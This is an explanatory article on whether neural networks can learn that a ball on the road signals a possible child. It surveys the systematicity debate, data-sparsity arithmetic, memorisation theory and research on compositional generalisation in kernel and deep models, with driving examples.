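# Can neural networks learn that a ball on the road means a child may follow?

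## What the ball-and-child example asks of a neural network

The ball-and-child example is common in writing about automated driving. A ball rolls into the road, and a human driver slows down even though no child is in sight, because a child may run after it. The question is whether a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, can learn to make the same inference. Learning this is hardest when the examples include few or no cases of a child following a ball into traffic.

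The ball in this scene is a precursor, a visible cue that helps a viewer infer a hazard before seeing it. The child is a latent hazard, a danger that the scene makes likely but that is not yet visible. Neither the ball nor the road indicates the danger alone, since a ball in a park is no hazard to drivers and most stretches of road have no child about to run into them. This is a compositional association, a link from a combination of cues to a consequence that neither cue has by itself.

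### Where the example comes from

The claim that machines cannot make the inference goes back at least to *Self-driving cars*, a 2012 white paper by KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research, who interviewed more than 25 executives, officials and other experts for it. The paper lists perception of the surroundings first among the limitations of cars that rely on sensors. It says that people combine memories with what they sense to anticipate what is likely to happen, so a ball on the road makes them expect a child. "Artificial intelligence cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking," it concludes. An engineer at the supplier Continental told the interviewers that the algorithms would have to replace more than 16 years of human learning. The paper uses the ball as an illustration and cites no test of it.

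Three years later the geographer John Adams (2015), in *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, quoted the sentence and said it was already out of date. He thought that programming a car to anticipate the child was easy and that choosing the car's response was hard, because children would make a game of stopping a car that brakes for every ball. He cited no test either, and he understated the difficulty of the programming. An engineer can write a rule that a ball means a possible child, but that rule covers only balls, and somebody must then write others for a riderless scooter or a dog trailing its lead. Learning from data is appealing because nobody would have to write all these rules. KPMG (2017) had become optimistic for this reason, and presented deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as the technique that would make full autonomy possible.

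In a 2019 essay for *Aeon* on how to teach a car that a snowman won't walk across the road, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that more training data or more explicit rules will "probably" not solve the problem of unusual situations. She argued that cars need common sense, by which she meant broad knowledge of the world and the ability to adapt it to new circumstances. One of her examples was a ball that a child or a dog may come running to retrieve. Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019) quoted the essay, and The Next Web republished it in full as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021).

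Her reasons concern how people get such knowledge. Infants seem to start with some notion of objects, causes and other agents, and by about five months they know that an object still exists when another hides it. They then explore, move about, and get adults to teach them. The networks of her day started with no such notions and learned statistical patterns from examples people labelled. She thought hand-built catalogues of common sense would not close the gap, because much of what people know intuitively has never been written down or even consciously noticed.

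That last point is strong in general but weak for this example, because the expectation that a child follows a ball has been in print since at least 2012, and Mitchell states it in her own essay. The training data of a network trained on large amounts of web text very likely includes it. Her wider claim, that learning from data without the right innate knowledge will fall short, is a conjecture about what training can produce, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

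### How a network learns, and how to test what it learned

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn, two critics of the method, described a neural network as many simple units with connections between them, and the description still holds. Each connection has a weight, which scales the number passing along it. Each unit adds up the scaled numbers it receives from other units and passes on a result that depends on the sum. For a unit with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the output is $f(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)$, where $f$ may be as simple as a threshold. The weights are the network's only lasting memory, and learning means changing them.

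Suppose a network is trained on recordings of human drivers to copy what they did, which is called imitation learning. Its input is the pixels of a camera image, and its output is a speed. The training procedure repeatedly feeds in an image, compares the network's speed with the one the driver chose, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The procedure has no rule about balls or children, so it can directly train the network to slow for a ball only if the recordings include situations where doing so reduces the error.

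The training distribution is the mix of situations the examples come from, including how often each occurs. It might include many thousands of empty streets, several hundred balls on grass, and no balls on asphalt. Most of the corrections to the network come from common situations, so a rare one, such as a ball in traffic, has little influence on what it learns.

A neural network has layers of units between its input and output, and nobody specifies what the activity of those units should be. The pattern of activity that an image produces in these layers is the image's internal representation. Two images with similar patterns will tend to get similar outputs, so the network's output for a ball on a road depends heavily on whether the pattern is close to that of a ball on a lawn or to that of a road with a dark patch on it.

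To find out what a network has learned, researchers keep some examples out of training and test on those. This guards against rote memory, because the network has no stored answers for the new examples. What the test can show depends on how the examples are chosen. If a researcher sets aside a random tenth of all images, the test images are new but contain the same kinds of combination as the training images. If the researcher instead removes every image of a ball on a road and tests on those, success means that the network behaved correctly on a combination of familiar parts that never occurred together in training, which is called compositional generalisation.

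### Three abilities in one scene

A driver who slows for the ball might be drawing on any of three abilities, and they need very different things from the data.

The simplest possibility is direct association, in which the training data include cases where a ball rolled out and a child came after it, and the network learns to slow for the ball. To show this, a researcher would test the network on new recordings of the same kind and check that the car slows before the child is visible. The researcher would also train a second network on the same data without those cases. If it slows just as much, the association came from somewhere else. The test also needs scenes with a plastic bag or a cardboard box in place of the ball, because the network may have learned to slow for any small moving object, or for the narrow residential streets where the recorded balls appeared. In the second case, the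 street would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

A network might also recognise a ball on a road after seeing balls only on lawns, beaches and shop shelves. The evidence would be a correct label or outline for the ball in images of balls on roads, which were withheld from training. This test doesn't check whether the network predicts that a child may follow, so a car could pass it every time and still drive on at full speed, treating the ball as a small, light object that it can safely run over.

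In the harder case, which requires inference, the training data contain no recording or description of a ball leading a child into the road. They do contain the separate facts that children play with balls, that a child who loses a ball runs after it, and that cars injure people who step in front of them. The network has to link these facts to reach a conclusion that appears in none of its examples. Slowing down for a ball would be weak evidence that it had done so, because a network that slows for anything unusual would do the same. Stronger evidence would be slowing that varies with how likely a child is to follow. The car should slow more for a rolling ball than for a flat one that has lain in the gutter for a week, and more beside a playground than on a motorway. An experimenter who controls the data could also train a network in a simulated world where children never chase balls. If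 that network slowed just as much, the first network's slowing would not depend on having learned that children chase balls.

The ball-and-child story is also common in web text, so a network trained on that text may be repeating a direct association between words when it answers that a child may follow. A fairer test would use a precursor that has the same logic but that nobody has written about. Even a system that answers correctly might not brake, because answering and driving are separate outputs.

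### The argument that networks lack systematicity

Doubts about whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned are older than self-driving cars. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against connectionism, the research programme that models the mind with networks, began with the observation that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this connection between abilities systematicity. It would be puzzling if people learned a language by memorising sentences from a phrase book, since one can memorise any of those sentences without the rest.

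Their explanation was that sentences are made of parts that can be rearranged to make other sentences. They held that thought is systematic too. An animal that can pick out the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably learn to pick out the reverse. So the mental representation of "John loves the girl" must be built from the same pieces as that of "the girl loves John". In a network as they understood it, a representation is a set of active units without this structure. If one unit stands for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one loved", they are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". Similarly, a unit for "ball on grass" would not help the network with "ball on road". They allowed that a network might serve as the hardware for a system with properly structured representations, but then the structure would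 explain why thought is systematic, and the network would be a detail of implementation.

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1993) replied that the argument is too broad. As stated, it applies to every neural network, including those that implement a conventional computer, and everyone agrees that those can handle structured sentences. He thought the mistake was to extend a conclusion about localist representation, where each concept has its own unit, to distributed representation, where a concept is a pattern over many units. With one unit per concept, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same three units, so they are indistinguishable. A distributed pattern for John can differ depending on whether he loves or is loved.

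Chalmers backed this with an experiment. Five words for each of three slots gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive counterparts. One network learned to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units. A second network learned to turn the pattern of an active sentence directly into the pattern of its passive, without first taking the sentence apart. Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. It got all 50 right, whereas a look-up table would have done no better than chance on sentences it had not stored. It did equally well turning passives into actives.

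This works as an existence proof, but only for a narrow case. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was tested on anything new. The training pairs covered a random 60 per cent of the possible sentences and almost certainly included every word in every position. Chalmers himself noted that people can learn the passive without seeing more than half of all sentences. The passive of a sentence also follows entirely from its words and their order, so nothing in the task resembles the child, a consequence that appears only when two particular things, the ball and the road, occur together.

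Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had already objected, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, that showing systematic networks are possible misses the point. The same architecture allows unsystematic networks just as readily, so it cannot explain why minds are always systematic. Chalmers answered that the unsystematic networks are the wrong ones, and that a brain with different wiring might be unsystematic too. He conceded that an account of how development reliably produces the right kind was still missing. For driving, that concession matters more than the rest of the dispute. Some setting of the weights surely makes a car slow for the ball, but whether training on ordinary data produces such a setting is an empirical question that arguments about architecture do not answer.

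Systematicity would not be enough in any case. If a systematic network can represent a child running after a ball across a lawn, it can also represent a child running after a ball into a road. Expecting the child to appear also requires knowledge of what children do.

### New features and new relations

The examples so far have treated a scene as a list of features, such as the object being a ball and the place being a road. In a new combination, each feature is familiar but they haven't appeared together before. Many real scenes are also new in the number of objects and how they relate to one another, such as who is in whose path or which signal governs which car.

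In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) worked out what data can establish about scenes of this second sort. In their traffic example, the objects are signals, pedestrians and cars, and the relations are "controls" and "is in the path of". A skeleton is an arrangement of particular objects and relations. The same causal mechanism governs every car in every skeleton. Apart from some random lapses, a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians, or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing.

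They proved that, without further assumptions, for any causal model there is another that fits the data from all the observed skeletons equally well but makes different predictions for a new one. This holds even for passive prediction, where nobody intervenes. Their example adds just one signal. If no car in the observed scenes responds to more than one signal, the rule "brake if at least one signal shows walk" fits exactly as well as "brake if an odd number of signals show walk". But when a car responds to two signals that both show walk, and nobody is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, and no amount of data from the observed scenes can show which rule is right.

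The one-signal scenes do determine the two-signal case under the assumption that the mechanism depends only on whether any walk signal is present. In simulations without that assumption, Ejaz and Bareinboim trained networks that had to use the same mechanism for every car. These networks estimated causal effects well for cars with the same number of related signals and pedestrians as in training, or fewer. They failed for the car with two signals when training had shown at most one, but succeeded once a second training scene included that case.

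The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a rival model exists, not that a trained network will learn it, and every network has built-in biases that favour some rules over others. The simulated networks also had an easier task than the driver. They received a list of the objects present and the relations between them, whereas the driver has to infer that there is a child behind the parked car.

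In the ball example, the assumption would be that children chase balls the same way everywhere. Let $q$ be the probability that a loose ball belongs to a child at play, and $r$ the probability that a child who loses a ball runs straight after it. The probability that a child follows the ball into the road is then roughly $q \times r$, and a network could learn both numbers from parks and gardens without ever seeing a ball in traffic. But many children have learned to stop at the kerb. To the extent that this changes how they chase balls, the ball and the road interact, meaning that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. A network can't learn the size of this interaction from balls on lawns. The driver can still tolerate a good deal of error, because slowing down is justified as long as the probability is well above what it is on a street with no ball.

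## How often the combination appears in ordinary training data

A network trained on recorded driving needs enough examples of balls on the road to estimate how likely a child is to follow one. The following example uses invented numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

### A hundred balls and five children

Suppose a company logs 10 million miles of ordinary driving, and a ball turns up on the road ahead once every 100,000 miles. The logs then contain 100 such cases. Suppose a child follows the ball in 5 of them. The observed rate is 5 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be somewhat lower or higher. A common way to express this is the 95 per cent Wilson interval. For $k$ events in $n$ cases, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs between

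$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

which here gives about 2 to 11 per cent.

That is precise enough to show that a child is more likely to run into the road when there is a ball. Suppose children also run into the road 200 times in the same logs with no ball in sight. The 10 million miles contain 100 million stretches of a tenth of a mile, so the base rate is about 2 in a million stretches. Even the bottom of the interval is about ten thousand times higher.

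The same 100 cases are too few to compare different kinds of street. If they are split evenly among 20 kinds, each kind has 5 balls and an average of 0.25 children, so at least 15 kinds have no child. The interval for the share of balls with a child runs from 0 to 43 per cent for a kind with no child in 5 cases, and from 4 to 62 per cent for a kind with one. These intervals overlap too much to tell which street is more dangerous. Collecting 100 balls for each kind of street would take 200 million miles of driving.

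An overall rate of 5 per cent could be an average across streets with very different rates. Perhaps about a fifth of the balls appear near playgrounds, and a child follows 20 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. A network that had learned only the overall rate would underestimate the risk near playgrounds and overestimate it elsewhere.

Injuries and deaths are much rarer than children following balls. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on predicting crashes, cites a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023. At that rate, 10 million miles of driving would contain on average about 0.13 deaths from all causes, so a network that had to learn about balls from fatal crashes would have almost no examples.

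### Combinations outgrow the data

Each further cue that matters cuts the number of matching cases. If half of the 100 balls appear beside parked cars, a tenth of those at dusk, and a fifth of those on a wet road, only one ball matches all three cues, most likely with no child following it. Real cues are correlated, since children play outside more on dry afternoons than on wet evenings. Common combinations therefore have more cases than this arithmetic suggests, and uncommon ones have fewer.

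The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of cues. If each of $m$ cues can take $v$ values, there are $v^m$ combinations, so ten yes-or-no cues give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. A world with 1,000 kinds of object has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations that occur in the training data, and adding cues lowers it much faster than adding miles of driving data raises it.

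Very large datasets have the same problem. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) looked at LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. They paired a set of nouns with a set of adjectives and found that most of the possible pairs never occur in it. The rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple", which are unusual but easy to picture.

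The grid somewhat overstates the gap. People don't caption everything they photograph, so the images may well include tiny seats that nobody described as tiny. Some cells are also empty because the combination makes little sense, such as a liquid bed. But the grid covers only pairs, and a ball on a residential street beside parked cars already combines three cues.

More data of the same kind, such as a car company's repeated recordings of the same motorway commute, does not necessarily help. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on images of a few combinations, then gave them four times as many images of those same combinations. Accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on combinations missing from training.

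A network doesn't need data for every combination of conditions. If a wet road lengthens the braking distance but doesn't affect whether a child follows a ball, the network can estimate the child's behaviour from wet and dry cases together. The 5 per cent figure above already pools all the cases. But five children are too few to establish which differences are safe to ignore, so the network has to get that from other data or from its built-in biases.

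### What a network gains from memorising rare cases

Driving data have a long tail of events that are each rare but together common. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a network learning from long-tailed data should not ignore an event it has seen only once, even though a single case could be a fluke.

He wanted to explain why the best image classifiers available were ones that fit their training data very closely, which older theory had treated as a fault. Image classifiers often get 95 to 100 per cent of their training images right but only 50 to 80 per cent of new ones, and they can fit even randomly assigned labels.

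In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, shown in close-up, in foliage and in the sky. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once, and the learner may not be able to infer that example's label from the others. Remembering the example helps if its subpopulation makes up around $1/n$ of all cases, because more of it will probably turn up later. If the subpopulation is far rarer, remembering the example brings no real benefit. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones.

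To make this exact, Feldman defined how much a training procedure $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of an example $x_i$ in a dataset $S$:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained network and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. The value is high when the network gets the example right only because it was in the training data.

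He then proved that a learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of examples that appear only once and that it gets wrong. The factor $\tau_1$ is, in effect, the average true frequency of the items that appeared once. He gave the example of 50,000 kinds of item, with the $i$-th most common having a frequency proportional to $1/i$, from which he drew 50,000 examples. About 17 per cent of the examples appear only once. A learner that fails to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to its error, compared with a best possible error of about 15 per cent with ten classes.

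The argument applies only partly to the ball, because it assumes that all members of a subpopulation have the same label, and a child follows only some balls. A network that memorised the single ball it had seen on a certain kind of street would predict the same outcome next time, and in the invented logs that outcome is "no child" 19 times out of 20. The human driver's action is a more consistent label. If nearly everyone slows for a ball, one memorised case is enough to teach the right action. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) raises similar reservations about such theories, noting that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong and that it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical datasets.

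Memorising the ball on one street also doesn't guarantee a correct response to a combination that never occurred. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed that memorisation can help there too, depending on the model's structure. They proved that a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of its input features, can learn a feature's weight from a single example and then handle new combinations of such features. They also tested networks that had to predict the sum of the numbers represented by three images. Ten of the images were handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, and each appeared in exactly one training example. The test inputs paired these characters in ways that had never occurred in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had a test loss (a measure of error,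 where lower is better) between 0.14 and 0.18. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23.

The condition is that the effects are additive. In a sum, each number contributes the same amount regardless of the others, so there is no interaction to learn. Suppose a network has learned from lawns that balls carry a tiny danger, and from empty streets that roads do too. If it adds the two, the total is still tiny, and the car keeps driving even though a child may follow the ball.

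### Learning from outcomes, from drivers and from text

How much the 100 balls can teach also depends on what the network has to predict.

Suppose the network's task is to predict where every road user will be a few seconds later. Only the 5 recordings in which a child follows the ball then contain what it most needs to learn, although the other 95 show how often no child follows. Those five show the child itself, coming from the same side as the ball, so the network has a reason to represent a possible child behind the parked car. It can also learn from footage of children chasing balls on the pavement or in a park beside the road. With only five children in the road, though, it could easily learn to rely on something they shared by chance, such as a hedge.

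Imitation learning can use more of the same logs. Drivers slow down before they know whether a child is coming, so if they all slowed, the network could learn to slow from all 100 cases, twenty times as many as the cases with a child. But the recording contains only the driver's speed, not the inference that led her to slow. The network could reproduce that speed by learning to brake for balls, without learning that a child may follow. That rule would not cover a riderless scooter, which calls for the same inference but appears in no recorded example. If only half of the drivers slowed, and nothing in the images explained which half, a network trained to minimise squared error would settle on a speed in between, which might be too fast to stop for a child.

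A network can learn the link from text, without any recordings. *How to read the road for hidden dangers*, on the British driver-training site Safe Driving for Life, says of a ball rolling across the road that "a child will probably run after it", and then probably run back with the ball. A hazard-perception guide on the Canadian site DriveSmartBC (2025) uses a ball rolling out as its example of an early warning sign. The link also appears in quiz questions. DrivingTests.co.nz's *You are driving past a line of parked cars* asks what to do when a ball bounces into the road, and explains that the driver should slow down because a child might run after it. Mock Theory Test's *You're driving past a line of parked cars* asks British learners almost the same question, and one of the options is to slow down and be ready to stop for children.

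Government material comes close to stating the rule. *Identifying hazards when driving*, from Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads, lists a "child chasing a ball onto the road" as a hazard, but in that situation the driver can already see the child. *Road safety tips to teach your children*, from New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, tells parents that a child whose ball goes onto the road should first ask an adult to get it. Both pages still mention the ball, the road and the child together in a few words.

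A language model learns by predicting the next word in text like this, so training directly rewards it for continuing "a ball rolls into the road" with a child. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model combined separate facts about children, balls and cars. Feldman's definition compares the model with one trained without the relevant examples, but that comparison is hard to make here. Removing one web page would change little, because other pages state the same rule. An experimenter would have to find and remove every statement of the rule, including paraphrases and quiz questions, and then pay for a new training run.

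The text also leaves out how often a child follows, which is what a driver most needs to know after learning the rule. In the invented logs, "probably" would exaggerate the chance at least tenfold. A sentence about a ball also doesn't show what a ball half hidden by a bumper looks like from a moving car.

### Why rare cases carry little weight, and what can change that

Training reduces the average loss over all examples, so a case that makes up a millionth of the data has about a millionth of the influence on training, unless the network gets it very badly wrong. In the invented logs, learning what a ball predicts would reduce the loss only slightly. A common loss for predictions is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. A network that ignores balls gives each of the five children the base rate of 2 in a million, for a loss of about 13 per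 child and 66 in total. A network that correctly expects a child after 5 per cent of balls has a total loss of about 20 over all 100 cases. The difference is 46, spread over 100 million stretches of road. If the network instead learned to predict traffic slightly better on one stretch in a hundred, reducing the loss on each by 0.001, the total loss would fall by 1,000.

A network may still learn to use the ball. One with enough weights can improve on both, and the near-perfect training scores that Feldman set out to explain suggest that large networks often do. The small share matters when a network can't improve on both, for example because it is too small, it makes too few passes through the data, or training penalizes large weights.

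Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of such a penalty in their experiment with the rare characters. For the network that added up its three separate outputs, the penalty raised the training loss from 0.0004 to 0.0245, an increase an engineer could easily overlook. The loss rose much more, from 0.18 to 2.87, on the new pairs of rare characters, which barely affected the training average.

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on chosen examples by some factor:

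$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With $w_i = 1{,}000$ for the balls and 1 for everything else, the 100 cases count as much as 100,000 ordinary ones. If an engineer raises the weight of all 100 balls equally, the network still learns that a child follows in 5 per cent of them. But raising only the five cases with a child, by a factor of 19, makes them count as much as the other 95 together, so the network learns to put the chance of a child at 50 per cent. That might be acceptable in a car designed to be cautious, but it overestimates the risk.

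Reweighting gives the chosen examples more influence on training but adds no new ones. There are still only five children, the interval is still 2 to 11 per cent, and a large weight makes the network more likely to memorise the hedge. Someone also has to know in advance that balls need extra weight and, as with hand-written rules, may not think to include scooters.

Targeted collection adds data. If cars already on the road save every clip with a ball in it until they have 1,000, and a child follows in 50 of them, the interval for how often a child follows narrows to between 3.8 and 6.5 per cent. Each of the 20 kinds of street then has about 50 clips, but still only two or three in which a child follows. The fleet has to drive 100 million miles to collect the clips, but the company has to store and label only the clips themselves.

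Li and colleagues propose collecting near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common. They cite SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. They conclude from a mathematical analysis that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient. They would add cases where a model puts the probability of a crash above some threshold, which should make the estimates less variable.

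The proposal does not fully cover the ball example. When no child follows the ball, nothing is on a collision course, so a measure such as time to collision would not pick out the case. A model's estimate of crash probability would pick it out only if the model already associated balls with danger, which is what it was supposed to learn.

Simulation could supply any number of balls, but Li and colleagues point out that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, so dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road with late braking and poor visibility, don't occur at a realistic or controllable rate. Developers also tend to report the total distance simulated, not which combinations it covered. If a simulator placed balls and children independently, a network trained in it would correctly learn that a ball doesn't make a child more likely to appear. To teach the link, the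 designer has to build it into the simulator, and the network then learns whatever rate the designer chose.

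## Theory of when learning some combinations extends to others

If the training data contain balls and roads but no ball on a road, a network's prediction for a ball on a road depends on which other combinations the data contain and on how the network learns. Several theories try to work out this prediction. A four-cell table can show most of the difficulty.

### Ball and road in a two-by-two table

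Let $f(x_1,x_2)$ be the probability that a child is about to enter the car's path. The input $x_1$ is 1 if a ball is in view and 0 if not. The input $x_2$ is 1 if the place is a road with the car on it and 0 if it is somewhere like a park.

| | No road | Road |
|---|---|---|
| **No ball** | about 0 | about 0 |
| **Ball** | about 0 | never seen |

There are no cars in a park, so the left-hand column is zero whatever the children do. An empty road is nearly as safe, because a child ran out on about 2 in a million stretches in the invented logs.

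The simplest model gives each cue a fixed contribution, $f=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$. The three seen cells determine the three numbers, and the prediction for the fourth cell follows:

$$f(1,1)=f(1,0)+f(0,1)-f(0,0)\approx 0.$$

A car with this model would not slow down. In the invented logs, the interaction, $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$, is about 0.05, which is nearly all of the hazard.

Adding contributions on another scale doesn't help. Many networks add them to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of to the probability $p$. But a ball in a park makes no difference to the outcome, so its contribution is zero on any scale, and the model predicts the same for a ball on a road as for an empty road. Training can make the prediction slightly worse. If the contributions start at zero and the answer is "no child" in all three seen cells, each training step lowers the contributions of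 the ball and the road. The unseen cell, a ball on a road, has both, so it gets the lowest score of the four.

The additive model fits its data perfectly, but so does any other function that agrees with it on the three cells in that data. More data from the same cells cannot distinguish between these functions, as with Ejaz and Bareinboim's rival rules about walk signals.

### Adding "child nearby" as an intermediate variable

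Suppose the network also has an internal variable $c$, which is 1 if a child is nearby. It learns from parks that a child is near a loose ball, say, half the time. It learns from roads beside schools and playgrounds, where the children are in plain view, how often a nearby child ends up in front of a car, say 2 times in 100. That gives it a second table with all four cells filled.

| | No road | Road |
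|---|---|---|
| **No child nearby** | 0 | about 0 |
| **Child nearby** | 0 | 0.02 |

The network can now chain the two links:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid x_1)\,P(\text{danger}\mid c,x_2).$$

For a ball on a road this gives $0.5\times0.02$, or 1 per cent, plus a negligible amount for the case with no child. That is 5,000 times the rate for a road without a ball, so the car should slow down. The network had no training examples of a ball on a road, but it did not need to learn how those two interact because it had learned how a child and a road interact.

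The formula relies on two assumptions, and neither is quite true. The first is that a ball makes it equally likely that a child is nearby in a park and on a street, but parks have more children about. The second is that once a child is known to be nearby, the ball makes no further difference. But a child chasing a ball is probably watching the ball, while many of the children outside a school are walking along the pavement with a parent. This would be one reason why the 1 per cent falls short of the 5 per cent in the invented logs. Neither link captures this interaction between the ball and the child's behaviour.

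As the example shows, to get an unseen combination right, a network must have learned the missing interaction from something else and must use that same knowledge in the new case. Near schools the network sees the children, but behind the ball it has only a reason to expect one. If its link to danger starts from pixels that look like a child, an inferred child will not activate that link. The car will then drive on, even though the network has learned that a ball suggests a child and that a child means danger. Seeing a child and inferring one must therefore activate the same internal variable. Experiments, including those on chaining separate facts in text, can test whether ordinary training produces this sharing.

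The network must also be trained on a task for which the variable is useful, such as predicting the next few seconds of video rather than labelling objects.

### What a model with fixed features can add up

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what happens when a model cannot form new variables. They analysed kernel models, which have fixed internal features and learn only how to weight them in a final sum. The output of such a model can also be written as

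$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where $K(x,x_i)$ is the similarity between the features of the new input and those of training example $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a learned number. New inputs therefore get outputs like those of the training examples they resemble. Very wide networks, and networks with large initial weights, behave approximately like this.

Their theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a ball on a road is equally similar to a ball on a lawn and to a traffic cone on a road. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for compositional generalisation, since the features contain no other information that could help or mislead.

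The main result comes from splitting the similarity into parts. One part is common to all inputs, another comes from each single component that two inputs share, another from each pair they share, and so on. In the sum over training examples, only examples with both a ball and a road contribute to the part for that pair. If there are none, the part is zero. Leaving out the constant, the output for two components $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

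$$f=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

for a combination in the training data, and only $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$ for a new one.

With more components, the model can also use any smaller combination that occurred in training. If balls on roads occurred in training by day but never at dusk, the model can still use its ball-and-road term at dusk. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. The terms for complete combinations let the model fit any training data, but for a new combination it can only add up the values of parts that occurred together in training.

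In the ball table, all three seen outcomes are about zero, so the weights, which start at zero, barely move, and the model predicts no danger for the fourth cell. Adding a visible child as a third component would not change much. The training data would then include the dangerous pair of child and road, but the fourth cell has a ball, a road and no visible child. The pairs it shares with the training data are "ball, no visible child" and "road, no visible child", and both come from harmless scenes.

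Chaining facts is a problem for the same reason. In a task called transitive equivalence, six items belong to two hidden groups, and the model learns from some pairs whether the two items match. It should infer that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C. Suppose A and C are in one group, D and F are in the other, and the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new. The model needs

$$f_1(A)+f_2(C)>0,\quad f_1(D)+f_2(F)>0,\quad f_1(A)+f_2(F)<0,\quad f_1(D)+f_2(C)<0.$$

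The two positive sums add up to the same four terms as the two negative sums, so the total would have to be both above and below zero, which is impossible for any additive model. An additive model can learn an ordering, in which A beats B and B beats C, because it can give each item a fixed rank and compare the ranks.

Kernel models also make mistakes on tasks that addition can solve. In one such task, the model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, each shown as an arbitrary symbol, after training only on pairs that include a zero. Training finds the smallest weights that fit, which spreads the answer over all the available terms. Part of the answer to 3 + 0 ends up in the term for that particular pair, and this part is missing when the model has to add 3 and 3. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Let $S$ be the share of the representation devoted to each single component,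 which is at most one half when there are two, and let $p$ be the number of values that training pairs with every other value. They proved that, when the values average zero, the model's answer to a new sum is the correct one multiplied by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

With $S=0.4$ and $p=1$, $m$ is two thirds, so the model outputs 4 instead of 6. With $p=4$, $m$ is about 0.89. A self-driving car's network could make the same kind of error with effects that add up. If a wet surface and a downhill slope each lengthen the stopping distance by about 10 metres, a network that was never trained on both together might predict an increase of well under 20 metres.

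The leak gets worse as the features represent complete combinations more strongly. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that this happens as layers are added to networks with random weights and rectified linear units, a common type of unit. In the limit of many layers, such a network is a look-up table for its training data.

They also found a failure called shortcut bias in a task with a context and two features. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature value belongs to category 1 or category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case where the first feature is in category 2 and the second is in category 1. Of the three remaining combinations of categories, two have the answer "category 1" in context 1, and two have the answer "category 2" in context 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right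 from the context alone and memorise the rest, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer in every omitted case. The kernel models got either all or none of the omitted cases right, depending on how strongly they represented pairs.

The road could be such a shortcut in driving data. "No child" is the right answer for almost every stretch of road, so a model could predict it from the road alone and memorise the few exceptions.

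### From fixed features to learned ones

Deep networks change their features during training, so the proofs do not cover them. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore trained image networks on similar tasks, using pairs of handwritten digits for one type of architecture and pairs of small photographs for two others. A sum of terms for the parts predicted the networks' outputs well. In the addition task, the networks underestimated new sums, as the formula predicts, but less so when training covered more pairs. In the context task, they did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the two easier ones. Contrary to the theory, it made a difference in one of the settings whether the new values lay inside or outside the range covered in training.

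An additive model can solve these tasks, at least in principle. The results show that deep networks tend to add when adding is enough, but not that they can do nothing else. Lippl and Stachenfeld give no quantitative bounds for deep networks and did not test large language models.

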